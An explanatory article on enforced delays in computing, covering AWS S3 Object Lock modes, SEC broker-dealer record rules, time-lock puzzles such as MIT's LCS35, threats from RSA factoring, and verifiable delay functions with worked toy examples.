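# Enforced Waiting Periods in Computing: Time-Locks and Computational Delays as a Means of Governance

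## What an enforced delay is and how it differs from a rule

An enforced delay is a waiting period that a computing system imposes, so that an order to proceed early has no effect. A policy rule is a waiting period that people are told to observe but that someone with authority or access can waive. Most waiting periods in computing are policy rules. For example, a company may keep deleted files for a month before erasing them, a software project may announce changes some weeks ahead, or an AI developer may promise to leave a new model unused for a few days. Such rules last only as long as the people in charge want them to, which is good enough for many purposes but not when the wait is meant to bind those same people.

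An override is any way of ending a delay early, whether permitted or not. A policy rule always has one, but it takes some work to find out whether an enforced delay has one and who can use it.

### Two locks on the same file

Amazon sells both kinds of wait in a single product. Its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out file storage called S3, and an S3 feature called Object Lock stops customers from deleting or overwriting a stored file until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, most users cannot delete or overwrite the file, but a user with a special permission can if the request includes an extra line asking to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console adds that line by default, so a permitted user who clicks "delete" there will succeed, perhaps without noticing that the file was locked.

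In compliance mode, no user can delete the file before its retention date, not even the root user, which has full power over the customer's account. Users can move the date later, but they can't move it earlier or switch the file to the weaker governance mode. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode first, which seems wise, since a customer who types 2037 instead of 2027 in compliance mode can't correct the mistake.

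The customer can still get around the lock by closing the whole account. AWS keeps a closed account for 90 days, during which the customer can have it reopened, and then deletes its contents. Closing the account therefore gains nothing if the lock has less than 90 days to run, but it cuts a seven-year wait to about three months. Everything else stored in the account is deleted too, though a customer who keeps only the locked files there loses almost nothing extra. Closing an account doesn't always require its root user, because if the account belongs to a larger organisation, administrators can close it from the organisation's own console.

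The lock is also limited to one version of a file, so users can still save a new version under the same name. An ordinary delete request still returns a success message, but it only places a marker over the locked version and doesn't remove it.

### The record-keeping rules behind the locks

Much of the demand for such locks comes from financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep many of their records for three years and some for longer. Investigators depend on those records to detect fraud, and a firm under investigation has a motive to destroy them. Since 1997 the SEC has allowed electronic storage, at first only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase.

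Firms then asked whether this meant they had to use optical discs, on which the writing is physically permanent. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) also allowed ordinary magnetic disks, provided that control codes built into the system blocked every deletion until the retention period ended and nobody could turn those codes off. It did not accept passwords and approval procedures, which only lower the risk of erasure, or a digital fingerprint of each record, which reveals that someone altered the record but does not preserve the original. The SEC, which had no particular interest in cryptography, was distinguishing a policy rule from an enforced delay.

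The same interpretation gives two pieces of design advice that apply well beyond finance. The system should keep a record forever if it arrives without an expiry date, so that a forgotten setting makes the wait too long rather than too short. It must also allow extensions, since a subpoena may require a firm to keep records past their normal term. Object Lock allows extensions, but it leaves a file unlocked unless the customer sets a retention period or a hold for it, or a default for its storage area. Object Lock also guards against customers shortening an existing lock by reconfiguring it. A customer can have the retention period start from a later event, such as the closing of a contract, and can change the period's length while waiting for that event. But if a two-year setting has already put the release date at the start of 2029, cutting the setting to one year does not change that date.

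In an amendment that took effect in January 2023, the SEC (2022) loosened the requirement. Firms had complained that unerasable storage was expensive and served no purpose except compliance. The SEC acknowledged that its own staff usually asked for records from the firms' everyday systems and turned to the locked copies only when they suspected tampering. Firms may now choose a full audit trail instead. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the trail must hold: every change and deletion, its date and time, the person responsible where there is one, and whatever else it takes to re-create the original. Trade associations had wanted something looser still, a duty to have "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC turned this down because it named no "specific and testable outcome". (The rules may move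 again: Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that possible changes to broker-dealer record-keeping are on the agency's current list.)

Enforced delays are also testable, because someone with every relevant permission can order the action early and see whether it fails. An audit trail is less useful for delays than for records. A firm can undo the deletion of a record by re-creating it, but if the wait is there to keep a secret, or to stop an operator from reading its users' files, even a perfect log of the early release cannot undo the disclosure.

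### The four parts of a delay

Every waiting period, enforced or not, has four parts: what it holds back, what measures the time, what ends the wait, and who could shorten it. In compliance mode, the lock prevents the deletion of one version of a file, and Amazon's clocks measure the time. The wait ends when the current date passes the stored date. A delete request will then succeed, but the version remains until someone makes one.

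The fourth part is harder to assess. According to AWS's documentation, customers cannot shorten the term except by closing their account, but Amazon itself writes the software, runs the machines and sets the clocks. Cohasset Associates, a records-management consultancy, has reported that Object Lock can help customers meet the SEC's rules "when properly configured", as AWS puts it. That is useful to a broker whose regulator is concerned about the broker's conduct, but it would not reassure someone concerned about what Amazon could do.

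Other designs replace one part or another. In a time-lock puzzle, the clock is a long computation. The puzzle is an encrypted message whose key can be found only by doing many computing steps one after another. Release can also depend on a group of people who each hold a piece of a key. A timelock contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together), can queue an action in public and block it until a set time.

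Each of these changes who could shorten the wait, and enforcement is a matter of degree. A practical measure is the smallest set of people who would have to cooperate to break the wait, and what they would have to do, lose or risk. In governance mode, one employee could break it with one click. In compliance mode, one administrator could break it by waiting 90 days and losing the contents of an account, or an unknown number of Amazon's engineers could do so by risking their jobs and the company's reputation. If five organisations in different countries each hold a piece of a key and any three pieces open the lock, the smallest set is three organisations. When a wait is called "impossible to override", it nearly always means that many people would have to cooperate, that they would have to lose or risk a lot, or that nobody has worked out who they are.

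### What waiting periods are for

The simplest purpose of an enforced delay is to let people find errors while they are still easy to fix. AWS recommends one form of its lock as a recovery window against ransomware and accidental deletion, so the old version is still there when somebody notices the damage. A delay before a change takes effect can prevent the damage, provided that people can see the pending change and someone has the power to cancel it.

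A delay also gives others time to object. For an objection to have any effect, the pending change must be visible, and the objection must reach someone who can act on it before the delay ends. Where users can't stop or alter a change, a delay can at least let them leave. The exit window is the time between the announcement of a change and its effect, during which users can leave with their property. Its value depends on whether they can actually do so in that time. Thirty days' notice does little for a user who needs 60 days to copy their data out, or whose withdrawals the operator can freeze in the meantime.

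A cooling-off period is different because it protects the same person it restrains. Consumer law in many countries gives people who buy from a doorstep salesman several days to cancel. An organisation may want similar protection against decisions it makes in a panic or while racing a competitor.

An enforced delay can also deter coercion. Shops fit time-delay locks to their safes and post notices saying so, because a robber has little to gain from threatening a cashier who cannot open the safe for 15 minutes. The notice matters as much as the lock, and so does the absence of an override, because a robber would have reason to threaten anyone who could waive the wait.

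Cryptographers have mostly wanted delays for yet another purpose, fairness between parties. Medley, Loe and Quaglia put it first in *SoK*, their survey of delay-based cryptography. In a sealed-bid auction, nobody should see another's bid before bidding, and in a vote, nobody should know the running tally. A trusted third party could collect the entries and open them all at once, but then everyone has to agree on whom to trust. If each entry stays unreadable until after the deadline, the third party has less to do or is not needed.

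These purposes require different designs. When a delay is meant for finding errors, the pending action has to be public and easy to cancel. A sealed bid has to be secret, and the bidder must not be able to withdraw it after seeing how the others bid.

### Four cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, in effect a fingerprint. NIST, the US standards agency, asks two things of an approved one: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given new fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result, as NIST also notes. This makes possible a hash commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. Someone who publishes the fingerprint today and the file next month cannot swap the file in between.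 (If the file is short and guessable, such as "yes" or "no", others can hash every candidate and compare, so people add random text before hashing.)

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main use in delays is to let a system withhold a short key instead of a huge file. Once the key is released, nobody can undo the release.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys. The signer signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. According to NIST's glossary entry for *one-way hash algorithm*, signatures authenticate the signer and expose any later change to the data. They do not prove when the document was signed, because the signer can write any date into it.

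Secret sharing splits a secret among several people. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) opens with a puzzle: eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to some lock that all the others can open. That takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's alternative needs one number per person. Take the case where any two people should be enough. Draw a random sloping line whose height at zero is the secret, and give each person one point on it, away from zero. Two points fix the line and so the secret. One point is useless, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through it. To require *k* people, use a random curve

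f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret, and give person number *i* the value f(i). Any *k* values determine the curve. With *k* − 1 of them every secret remains equally likely, as long as the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number.

If *k* of *n* people are needed to open the secret, any *k* of them can open it early, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can keep it shut forever by refusing to take part. In a three-of-five scheme, any three people can do either. Raising the threshold makes early release harder but lets a smaller group block release altogether.

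These tools can fix the contents of a pending change, show who approved it and control who can read it, but they cannot measure time, so something else has to enforce a 30-day wait.

### A 30-day wait at a shared computing facility

Suppose several universities and companies share a computing facility, where they store data and run programs. A rule file on its machines sets who may use which resources and at what price, and who may read the stored data. The operator must publish any change to this file and wait 30 days before it takes effect. The wait gives users time to spot mistakes, protest, and, if necessary, move their data elsewhere.

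A waiting period set as a policy rule is a sentence in a contract. An administrator can edit the policy file on day three of the wait, and the machines will follow the new version at once. Users who find out may sue afterwards.

To enforce the delay, the operator could install a loading program that accepts a new rule file only if the file carries the operator's signature and its hash has been in a public log for 30 days. The file's text is public from the first day, but the file takes effect only after it passes the program's check. The program measures the 30 days by whatever clock it reads. Anyone who can set that clock forward, backdate a log entry, or replace the program with one that skips the check could shorten the wait. Anyone with physical access to the machines could bypass it by copying the data directly off the disks, without changing any rule. In an ordinary facility, all of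 these people work for the operator.

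## Time-lock puzzles: using computation as a clock

At the shared computing facility, the people bound by the 30-day wait also control the clock that measures it. A time-lock puzzle replaces that clock with a long calculation. In 1993, Timothy May raised the problem of encrypting messages so that they can't be read until a later date. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed two solutions in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996). One uses agents who publish keys on a schedule, and the other uses a puzzle that nobody has to guard.

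### Why a short key makes a bad clock

Rivest and colleagues describe but reject the obvious method, which is to encrypt the message with a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility. If a computer can test S keys per second and the wait should last T seconds, the sender encrypts the message with a random key of about log₂(2ST) bits and then throws the key away. A solver has to try half of the roughly 2ST possible keys on average, which takes T seconds.

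For a computer that tests a million keys per second and a wait of 30 days, the formula gives a key length of about 42 bits. Searching all 42-bit keys takes 51 days, so finding the right one takes about 25 days on average. But one solver in a hundred will find it within the first 12 hours by luck. The solver can also test the keys in any order and on any number of machines, so someone with 1,000 computers needs about 37 minutes on average.

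As the essay *Time-lock encryption* points out, a sender can largely remove the effect of luck by locking the message behind 100 short keys, all of them necessary, because a solver is very unlikely to find every one early. However, a solver with 1,000 computers can still search for the keys faster than a solver with one.

### Brute-force cost as an access rule

A search that money can shorten may still be useful as a price. In key escrow, users deposit copies of their encryption keys so that a government can read their messages when it has legal grounds. The same deposit would also let it read everyone's messages at once. Partial key escrow is meant to prevent this: users deposit only part of each key, and the government has to find the rest by brute force. (Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser worked on a verifiable version, which Rivest and colleagues cite as related work.)

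If 40 bits are missing and one machine tests a billion keys per second, finding a single key takes about nine minutes on average, and finding a million keys takes 17 years. So the rule makes mass surveillance expensive while leaving individual cases cheap. But 1,000 such machines would find the million keys in under a week, and the cost of reading old messages falls whenever hardware improves. A rule of this kind limits how many messages a government can afford to read, but a government with enough money can avoid the delay by buying more machines.

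Rivest and colleagues suggested an escrow scheme in which the government could get message keys only after a fixed period, such as a year. For this to work, finding the keys has to take that long no matter how many machines are used.

### Repeated squaring

The calculation they chose is repeated squaring modulo n, where "modulo n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a second machine has nothing to do. The setter, the person who makes the puzzle, goes through five steps:

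1. Choose two large secret primes p and q, and compute n = pq and φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
2. Estimate S, the number of squarings modulo n that the solver's computer can do per second, and set t = TS.
3. Encrypt the message with a random key K of 160 bits or more, which is far too long for anyone to find by search.
4. Pick a random number a between 1 and n, and hide the key by computing C_K = K + a^(2^t) mod n.
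5. Publish n, a, t, C_K and the encrypted message, and erase everything else, including p and q.

The solver starts from a and squares t times, which gives a², a⁴, a⁸ and eventually a^(2^t). Subtracting this final result from C_K gives K, the key that decrypts the message.

The setter can use the secret primes to avoid doing all t squarings, which would take a month for a one-month puzzle. By Euler's theorem, if a and n have no common factor, anyone who knows φ(n) can replace an exponent with its remainder after division by φ(n). The setter therefore computes e = 2^t mod φ(n) and then a^e mod n. For an n of 2,048 bits, that takes a few thousand multiplications, even if t is in the trillions. The solver knows n but not φ(n), and working out φ(n) from n is as hard as factoring n.

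This shortcut is a trapdoor, secret information that lets its holder skip the sequential work.

### A puzzle small enough to solve by hand

Take p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253, with a = 2 and t = 10. (The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum* works through the same numbers.) Starting from 2, the ten squarings modulo 253 give

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The third result, for example, is 3, the remainder when 16² = 256 is divided by 253. If the key is 100, the setter publishes C_K = 171, and a solver who reaches 71 subtracts it from 171 to get 100.

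The setter knows that φ(253) = 10 × 22 = 220. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 220 leaves a remainder of 144, so the answer is 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the setter multiplies 2¹²⁸, which is 36 modulo 253, by 2¹⁶, which is 9. The product is 324, which is 71 modulo 253.

With numbers this small, the shortcut saves only two multiplications out of ten. But if t were a million, the reduced exponent would be 56, and the setter would reach the answer, 163, in five squarings and two multiplications.

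The toy puzzle is also weak because the 21st squaring gives 4 again, and the chain repeats every 20 steps. A solver who noticed the cycle could skip most of a million squarings. Rivest and colleagues say that a setter can choose p, q and a to guarantee long cycles, but that this precaution should be unnecessary with large random numbers.

Nobody has proved that solvers can't find some other shortcut. Cryptographers rely on the sequential squaring assumption, which is roughly that without the factors of n, no number of processors can compute a^(2^t) in much less time than t squarings done one after another. In *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles*, Abadi, Grigor and colleagues (2023) state the security of the 1996 puzzle as a theorem that depends on this assumption, the difficulty of factoring n, and the strength of the cipher that encrypts the message. They count the puzzle as secure only if, until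 the time is up, an attacker can do essentially no better than a coin toss at guessing which of two known messages it contains, even after preparing in advance and using many processors.

### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, as MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary, Rivest used the method for a public challenge. The laboratory had filled a time capsule with relics of computing history, to be opened after 35 years or when somebody solved the puzzle, whichever came first. The puzzle, LCS35, has a 2,048-bit n and requires 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, starting from 2.

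To arrive at that number, Rivest had to forecast 35 years of computer hardware. Rivest's 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, gives the starting estimate as 3,000 squarings per second for a Java program, or 94.6 billion in the first year. Following the semiconductor industry's roadmap, Rivest assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. At 1999 speeds the puzzle would have taken about 840 years, so the 35-year estimate depended almost entirely on the forecast.

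In 2013 the forecast seemed too optimistic about hardware because processor clock rates had stopped climbing, and *Time-lock encryption* suggested that the puzzle might take far more than 35 years. In April 2019 Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it on an ordinary desktop processor, revealing a message that began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!" MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* puts the computing time at three and a half years, while the slides in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) give three years and three months.

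A second team, led by Simon Peffers, finished less than a month later. It had used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for one task, and a squaring method designed by Erdinç Öztürk to finish each step as quickly as possible. This took about two months. A chip manufactured for nothing but this calculation might need about six days, according to *Time-lock encryption*. Dividing the number of squarings by these times gives the speeds:

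| Solver | Time for the whole puzzle | Squarings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999, in Java | 840 years | 3,000 |
| Fabrot's desktop processor | 3.5 years | 720,000 |
| Peffers's FPGA | 61 days | 15 million |
| Purpose-built chip (estimate) | 6 days | 150 million |

Rivest's assumptions imply about 65,000 squarings per second for 2019. Fabrot's desktop was 11 times faster than that and the FPGA more than 200 times faster, although clock rates had never reached the 10 GHz forecast for 2012 in the roadmap. The forecast failed because each squaring came to need far fewer clock cycles, partly through better software and circuits. Nobody found a way to skip squarings or split them among machines, so LCS35 supports the sequential squaring assumption, though it is only one puzzle. It also shows that a setter can't use the assumption to predict how long a squaring will take.

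### Steps are not seconds

In 1996 Rivest and colleagues argued that solving time would not vary much, because the computers available to consumers were within a small constant factor of those available to intelligence agencies. But the FPGA was about 20 times faster than Fabrot's desktop. A setter who wants a secret to last 30 days must therefore plan for the fastest solver in the world, as Abadi and colleagues point out, and everyone else gets the secret late. If the puzzle takes the FPGA 30 days, Fabrot's desktop needs about 21 months.

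The clock also runs only while a computer is working on the puzzle. If someone starts a ten-year puzzle five years late, the message opens after about fifteen years. LCS35 went unsolved for 20 years, but Fabrot's processor worked on it for less than a fifth of that time. Rivest and colleagues thought their method best suited to puzzles that take less than a month, because someone has to keep a machine running for the whole wait.

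Keeping a computer working on the puzzle is hard because one undetected error ruins every later step. *Time-lock encryption* describes a remedy that Shamir proposed. The solver picks a small prime c and does all the squarings modulo c × n instead of n. Since c is prime, φ(c) is c − 1, so the solver can use the setter's shortcut to calculate the correct result modulo c and compare it with the computer's result reduced modulo c.

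Solving several puzzles at once takes less computing if the puzzles are linked. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, a server receives one message locked for 24 hours and another locked for 40. Solving both on time takes two processors and a total of 64 hours of computing. If the senders link their puzzles so that solving the first leads into the second, one processor can solve both in 40 hours. Abadi and colleagues also propose letting slow solvers hire a helper with faster hardware, who is paid only for a correct answer delivered on time. This sets an upper limit on the wait, which the original puzzle does not have.

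The setter knows the message from the start and can keep p, q or K. Outsiders can't verify that the setter erased them. The setter can therefore break the wait without anyone else's cooperation.

How much the setter's trapdoor matters depends on who is supposed to wait. Suppose the shared computing facility auctions off spare machine time and users submit their bids as puzzles. Each bidder already knows what is in the puzzle they set, so the trapdoor does no harm. If a bidder refuses to open a bid after the deadline, the others can open it by doing the squarings, which they could not do with a hash commitment.

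A puzzle can't enforce the 30-day notice of rule changes, because the operator wrote the new rules and can install them whenever the machines allow it. A puzzle can delay people from learning something, but it can't stop them from using what they already know. It is also a poor tool for catching mistakes, because no one can cancel or extend it once copies are in circulation.

Solvers may also need to convince others that they did the work. Rivest hid information about the factors of n in the LCS35 message, so anyone who doubted Fabrot's answer could check it with the shortcut. Verifiable delay functions allow such checks without revealing a trapdoor.

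### Puzzles that do not depend on factoring

Replacing squaring with a chain of hashes would leave solvers no factors to find, but the setter would have to compute the chain first. For a month-long puzzle, the setter would hash a random string, hash the result, and so on for a month, then use the last hash as the key. Solvers would have to repeat the whole chain to get that key.

*Time-lock encryption* also describes a way to shorten the setter's wait. The setter gives each of 720 machines a random string and has them all hash for one hour at the same time. The setter then uses the first machine's last hash to encrypt the second machine's starting string, the second machine's last hash to encrypt the third's, and so on. The setter publishes the first string unencrypted and the rest encrypted. A solver has to work through the 720 one-hour chains in order, which takes 30 days. The setter waits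 only an hour but uses 720 machine-hours, as many as the solver.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in 2011 that hash functions alone can't produce a puzzle that is quick to set but slow to solve. The result, summarised in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026), applies in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random table that both setter and solver can only look things up in. If the setter makes q lookups, a solver who can make many lookups at once can always finish in a number of rounds proportional to q. So a setter who hashes for one minute can't lock anything for a month. Setting a long puzzle quickly requires some extra structure, such as the secret factors of n.

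Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, used another source of structure, the randomized encoding. It disguises a program and its input so that whoever runs the disguised version learns only the output. Their puzzle encodes a program that idles for t steps and then prints the secret.

The security proof uses a program that solves any yes-or-no problem needing t sequential steps, then prints one secret for yes and another for no. This program's encoding looks just like the encoding of an idle program with the same output. Anyone who could open the idle program's encoding early could also open this one early, and so solve the problem in fewer than t steps, which contradicts the premise. The puzzle is therefore safe as long as the encoding is secure and some problem of this kind exists. Every time-lock puzzle needs such a problem to exist,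 whereas the 1996 puzzle needs one particular calculation, repeated squaring, to be sequential.

However, making such puzzles quickly requires encodings that Bitansky and colleagues could build only from indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still too slow for practical use. With ordinary cryptography, the setter does as much total work as the solver, though in parallel, and the puzzle grows in proportion to the delay, which makes a puzzle of 80 trillion steps infeasible.

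Newer constructions use lattice problems, which cryptographers hope will resist quantum computers. In one that Ananth and Lin list, the setter's work grows with the square root of the delay. A puzzle as long as LCS35 would take the setter about nine million steps, not counting other factors that depend on the security level.

In September 2026, Ananth and Lin themselves got around the impossibility result by making the puzzle a quantum state. As with the short key that Rivest and colleagues rejected, the setter hides one number among many and the solver searches for it. This fails with an ordinary puzzle because an attacker can copy it to any number of machines and split the search among them. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so only one search can run at a time. The setter hides the state among roughly T² possibilities. A quantum search can find it in about T rounds, but an attacker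 limited to far fewer rounds has almost no chance. OpenAI's ChatGPT proposed the approach that made these puzzles fast to generate.

Using one would require hardware that doesn't exist. By the paper's formula, a puzzle as long as LCS35 at a common security level (128 bits) needs on the order of 750,000 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, which would have to stay intact until the solver was done with them.

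### When factoring is faster than waiting

In practice, time-lock puzzles use repeated squaring, and anyone who factors n can open the puzzle at once. Factoring can be divided efficiently among many machines, so it favors people who can afford more of them, an advantage that repeated squaring was meant to remove. The n in a puzzle is the same kind of number used in public keys for RSA, the widely used encryption and signature system, so advances in breaking RSA also weaken the puzzles.

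In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That works out to some 1,100 graphics processors running in parallel, which could not have sped up Fabrot's squarings.

In November, Google DeepMind and academic cryptographers published two results on 1024-bit RSA, described in detail in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). One makes it easier to forge a signature, but the attacker has to send about four billion requests to the device that holds the private key. A time-lock puzzle has no such device, so this result doesn't affect it.

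The other result concerns factoring many 1024-bit numbers. After a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as factoring one of them, each further number should take about one-thirtieth as much. Factoring a single 1024-bit number directly would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years (one core-year is one processor core working for a year), so each further number would take roughly 17,000 to 33,000. Nobody has implemented the method yet, and the saving comes from a mathematical model. But the result weakens the defence of using a new n for every puzzle to make an attacker start from scratch each time. A setter should not use a 1024-bit n for any puzzle that must stay locked for years.

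Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit numbers remain secure against these attacks. At the end of November, rumours circulated that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim. Experts whom Geller (2026) quoted days later in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

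Quantum computers are the bigger threat to long locks. Shor's algorithm, known since 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer factor n efficiently. No existing machine is close to large enough, but estimates of the required size keep falling. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a billion physical qubits for a 2,048-bit number as of 2012 and 20 million as of 2019. By May 2025 the estimate was under a million, with a running time of less than a week, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025). In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) lowered the estimated number of the most resource-intensive operations to below a billion, on about 2,400 error-corrected qubits, each made up of many physical ones.

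The setter of a month-long puzzle can ignore all this, but the setter of a puzzle meant to run for decades can't, because they have to choose n today. Website owners can replace RSA keys that start to look weak, but nobody can replace the n in a puzzle that others have already copied. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US officials warn that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Publishing a time-lock puzzle gives them such data by design.

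A larger n helps against ordinary computers. The same US guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch to quantum-resistant methods. Federal agencies have until 2035 to complete the switch. Someone who seals a message for 35 years with either size of n is relying on RSA until 2061, 26 years after that deadline.

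## Verifiable delay functions: proving that the work was done

A verifiable delay function (VDF) is slow to compute, but its output comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly. The checker doesn't have to repeat the work or learn a trapdoor, as someone checking Fabrot's answer to LCS35 would.

A VDF also has no setter who knows the answer in advance. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) describes a lottery that takes its winning number from closing stock prices. A trader who can push k of those prices up or down in the last seconds can simulate 2^k outcomes and trade to get the best one. If the winning number is instead the output of a one-hour VDF applied to the prices, the market closes before the trader can learn which prices to aim for. An attacker with many machines can run the VDF on many sets of prices at once, but can't finish any run sooner. *High-Frequency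 Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) counts an attacker's VDF evaluations separately from ordinary hashes, because hardware and the length of the delay limit how many there can be.

### Setup, Eval and Verify

A VDF consists of three algorithms:

- Setup(λ, T) takes a security level λ and a number of steps T, and outputs public parameters pp.
- Eval(pp, x) takes an input x and, after T sequential steps, outputs a result y and a proof π.
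- Verify(pp, x, y, π) accepts or rejects. Its running time may grow with the logarithm of T but not with T itself, so doubling the delay hardly affects it.

Verify must accept every honest result, and the VDF must also be sequential and sound. Sequentiality concerns an attacker who studies the public parameters for as long as is feasible and only then receives a random x. Even with many processors, the attacker must have a negligible chance of finding y in much less than T steps. The attacker succeeds by finding y even without the proof, because a lottery cheat profits from knowing the number early. Soundness means that no attacker with feasible computing power can find an input, a wrong result and a proof that Verify accepts. Each input therefore has only one acceptable result, and whoever runs the lottery can't choose among several.

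### Wesolowski's proof

The two best-known VDFs both compute y = x^(2^T) mod n by repeated squaring, as in a time-lock puzzle, and differ in how they prove the result. In Wesolowski (2018), *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, the proof is a single number. It works as follows:

1. The prover computes y and sends it to the verifier.
2. The verifier sends back a random prime ℓ.
3. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q = floor(2^T/ℓ) and a remainder r, and sends π = x^q mod n.
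4. The verifier computes r = 2^T mod ℓ and accepts if π^ℓ · x^r = y modulo n.

The check works because 2^T = qℓ + r, so π^ℓ · x^r = x^(qℓ + r) = x^(2^T). When T is in the trillions, q is far too long to write out, so the prover uses long division to build up x^q one binary digit of q at a time. The verifier doesn't need q; it computes r with about log₂ T multiplications, then does two short exponentiations.

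In the earlier toy puzzle, n = 253, x = 2 and T = 10, and the prover has already found y = 71. If the verifier picks ℓ = 7, the proof is π = 2¹⁴⁶ mod 253 = 31, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2. The verifier calculates 31⁷ = 81 and 2² = 4 modulo 253, multiplies them to get 324, and subtracts 253 to get 71.

The prover has to commit to y before seeing ℓ. Someone who knew that ℓ would be 7 could choose any π, such as 5, and announce y = 5⁷ × 2² = 45 modulo 253, which would pass. Once y is fixed, a cheating prover has to extract a root. To prove the false answer 72, they need a number whose seventh power is 18 modulo 253. Anyone who knows that φ(253) = 220 can find it easily. Since 7 × 63 is one more than a multiple of 220, raising to the 63rd power undoes raising to the seventh, and 18⁶³ = 200 is a valid proof of the false answer. Cryptographers assume that nobody can do this for a random ℓ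 and a large n without knowing the factors of n. The trapdoor therefore lets its holder prove false results as well as skip the wait.

In practice no verifier is waiting to send a prime, so the prover derives ℓ by hashing the input and the claimed y. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch show in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* that this change requires a larger set of primes. For 128-bit security, a live verifier can choose from the first 2¹²⁸ primes. If the hash chose from the same set, a cheating prover could privately try false answers until the hash gave a prime they had prepared for, which would take only about 2⁶⁴ attempts. The hash must therefore choose from the first 2²⁵⁶ primes.

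### Pietrzak's halving proof

In Pietrzak (2018), *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*, the prover also sends the halfway point of the chain, μ = x^(2^(T/2)). The verifier then has two claims to check, that T/2 squarings lead from x to μ and that T/2 squarings lead from μ to y. To combine them into one, both sides use a random number r to compute x′ = x^r · μ and y′ = μ^r · y. The remaining claim is that T/2 squarings lead from x′ to y′. If the original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating this about log₂ T times leaves a single squaring, which the verifier computes.

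In the toy example, the halfway point is μ = 81. With r = 3, the new claim is that squaring x′ = 142 five times gives y′ = 144. This is correct, since the successive squares are 177, 210, 78, 12 and 144. The verifier can shorten the proof by stopping the halving early and doing the last squarings directly.

For a 2,048-bit n and T = 2⁴⁰, about 18 days of squaring at the speed of Fabrot's desktop, the two methods compare like this:

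| | Wesolowski | Pietrzak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proof | 1 number (256 bytes) | 40 numbers (10 KB) |
| Short exponentiations to check it | 2 | 80 |
| Extra time to make it | 4 hours on 100 processors | 3 minutes on one processor |
| Can someone with the factors of n prove a false result? | Yes | No, if n is the product of two "safe" primes |

(A prime p is safe if (p − 1)/2 is also prime.) Wesolowski's shorter proofs suit a blockchain, where thousands of computers store and check every proof. For a single 18-day wait, Pietrzak's method is convenient because it produces the proof quickly, and the proof's 10 KB size hardly matters. With either method, someone who knows the factors can find the correct y at once and skip the waiting period.

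### What a valid proof shows

A valid proof shows that y = x^(2^T) modulo n. If nobody has a trapdoor or a shortcut, then someone did T squarings in a row, starting from x. The proof doesn't identify who did them, because it contains no secret that belongs to a particular person, and a rented machine could have done the work.

A VDF proof doesn't show when the prover did the squarings. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, consider a prover who uses the hash of a message as the input x. The prover can choose the message in January, finish the squarings in February and present the proof in June as if the work had just ended. A timestamp on the proof doesn't help, because it records when the proof was published, not when the work began. They propose using a fresh challenge, a random value that nobody can predict before its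 public release. The prover hashes it together with the message, a session number and T to get x. Work on that x can't begin before the release, unless the source leaks the value early.

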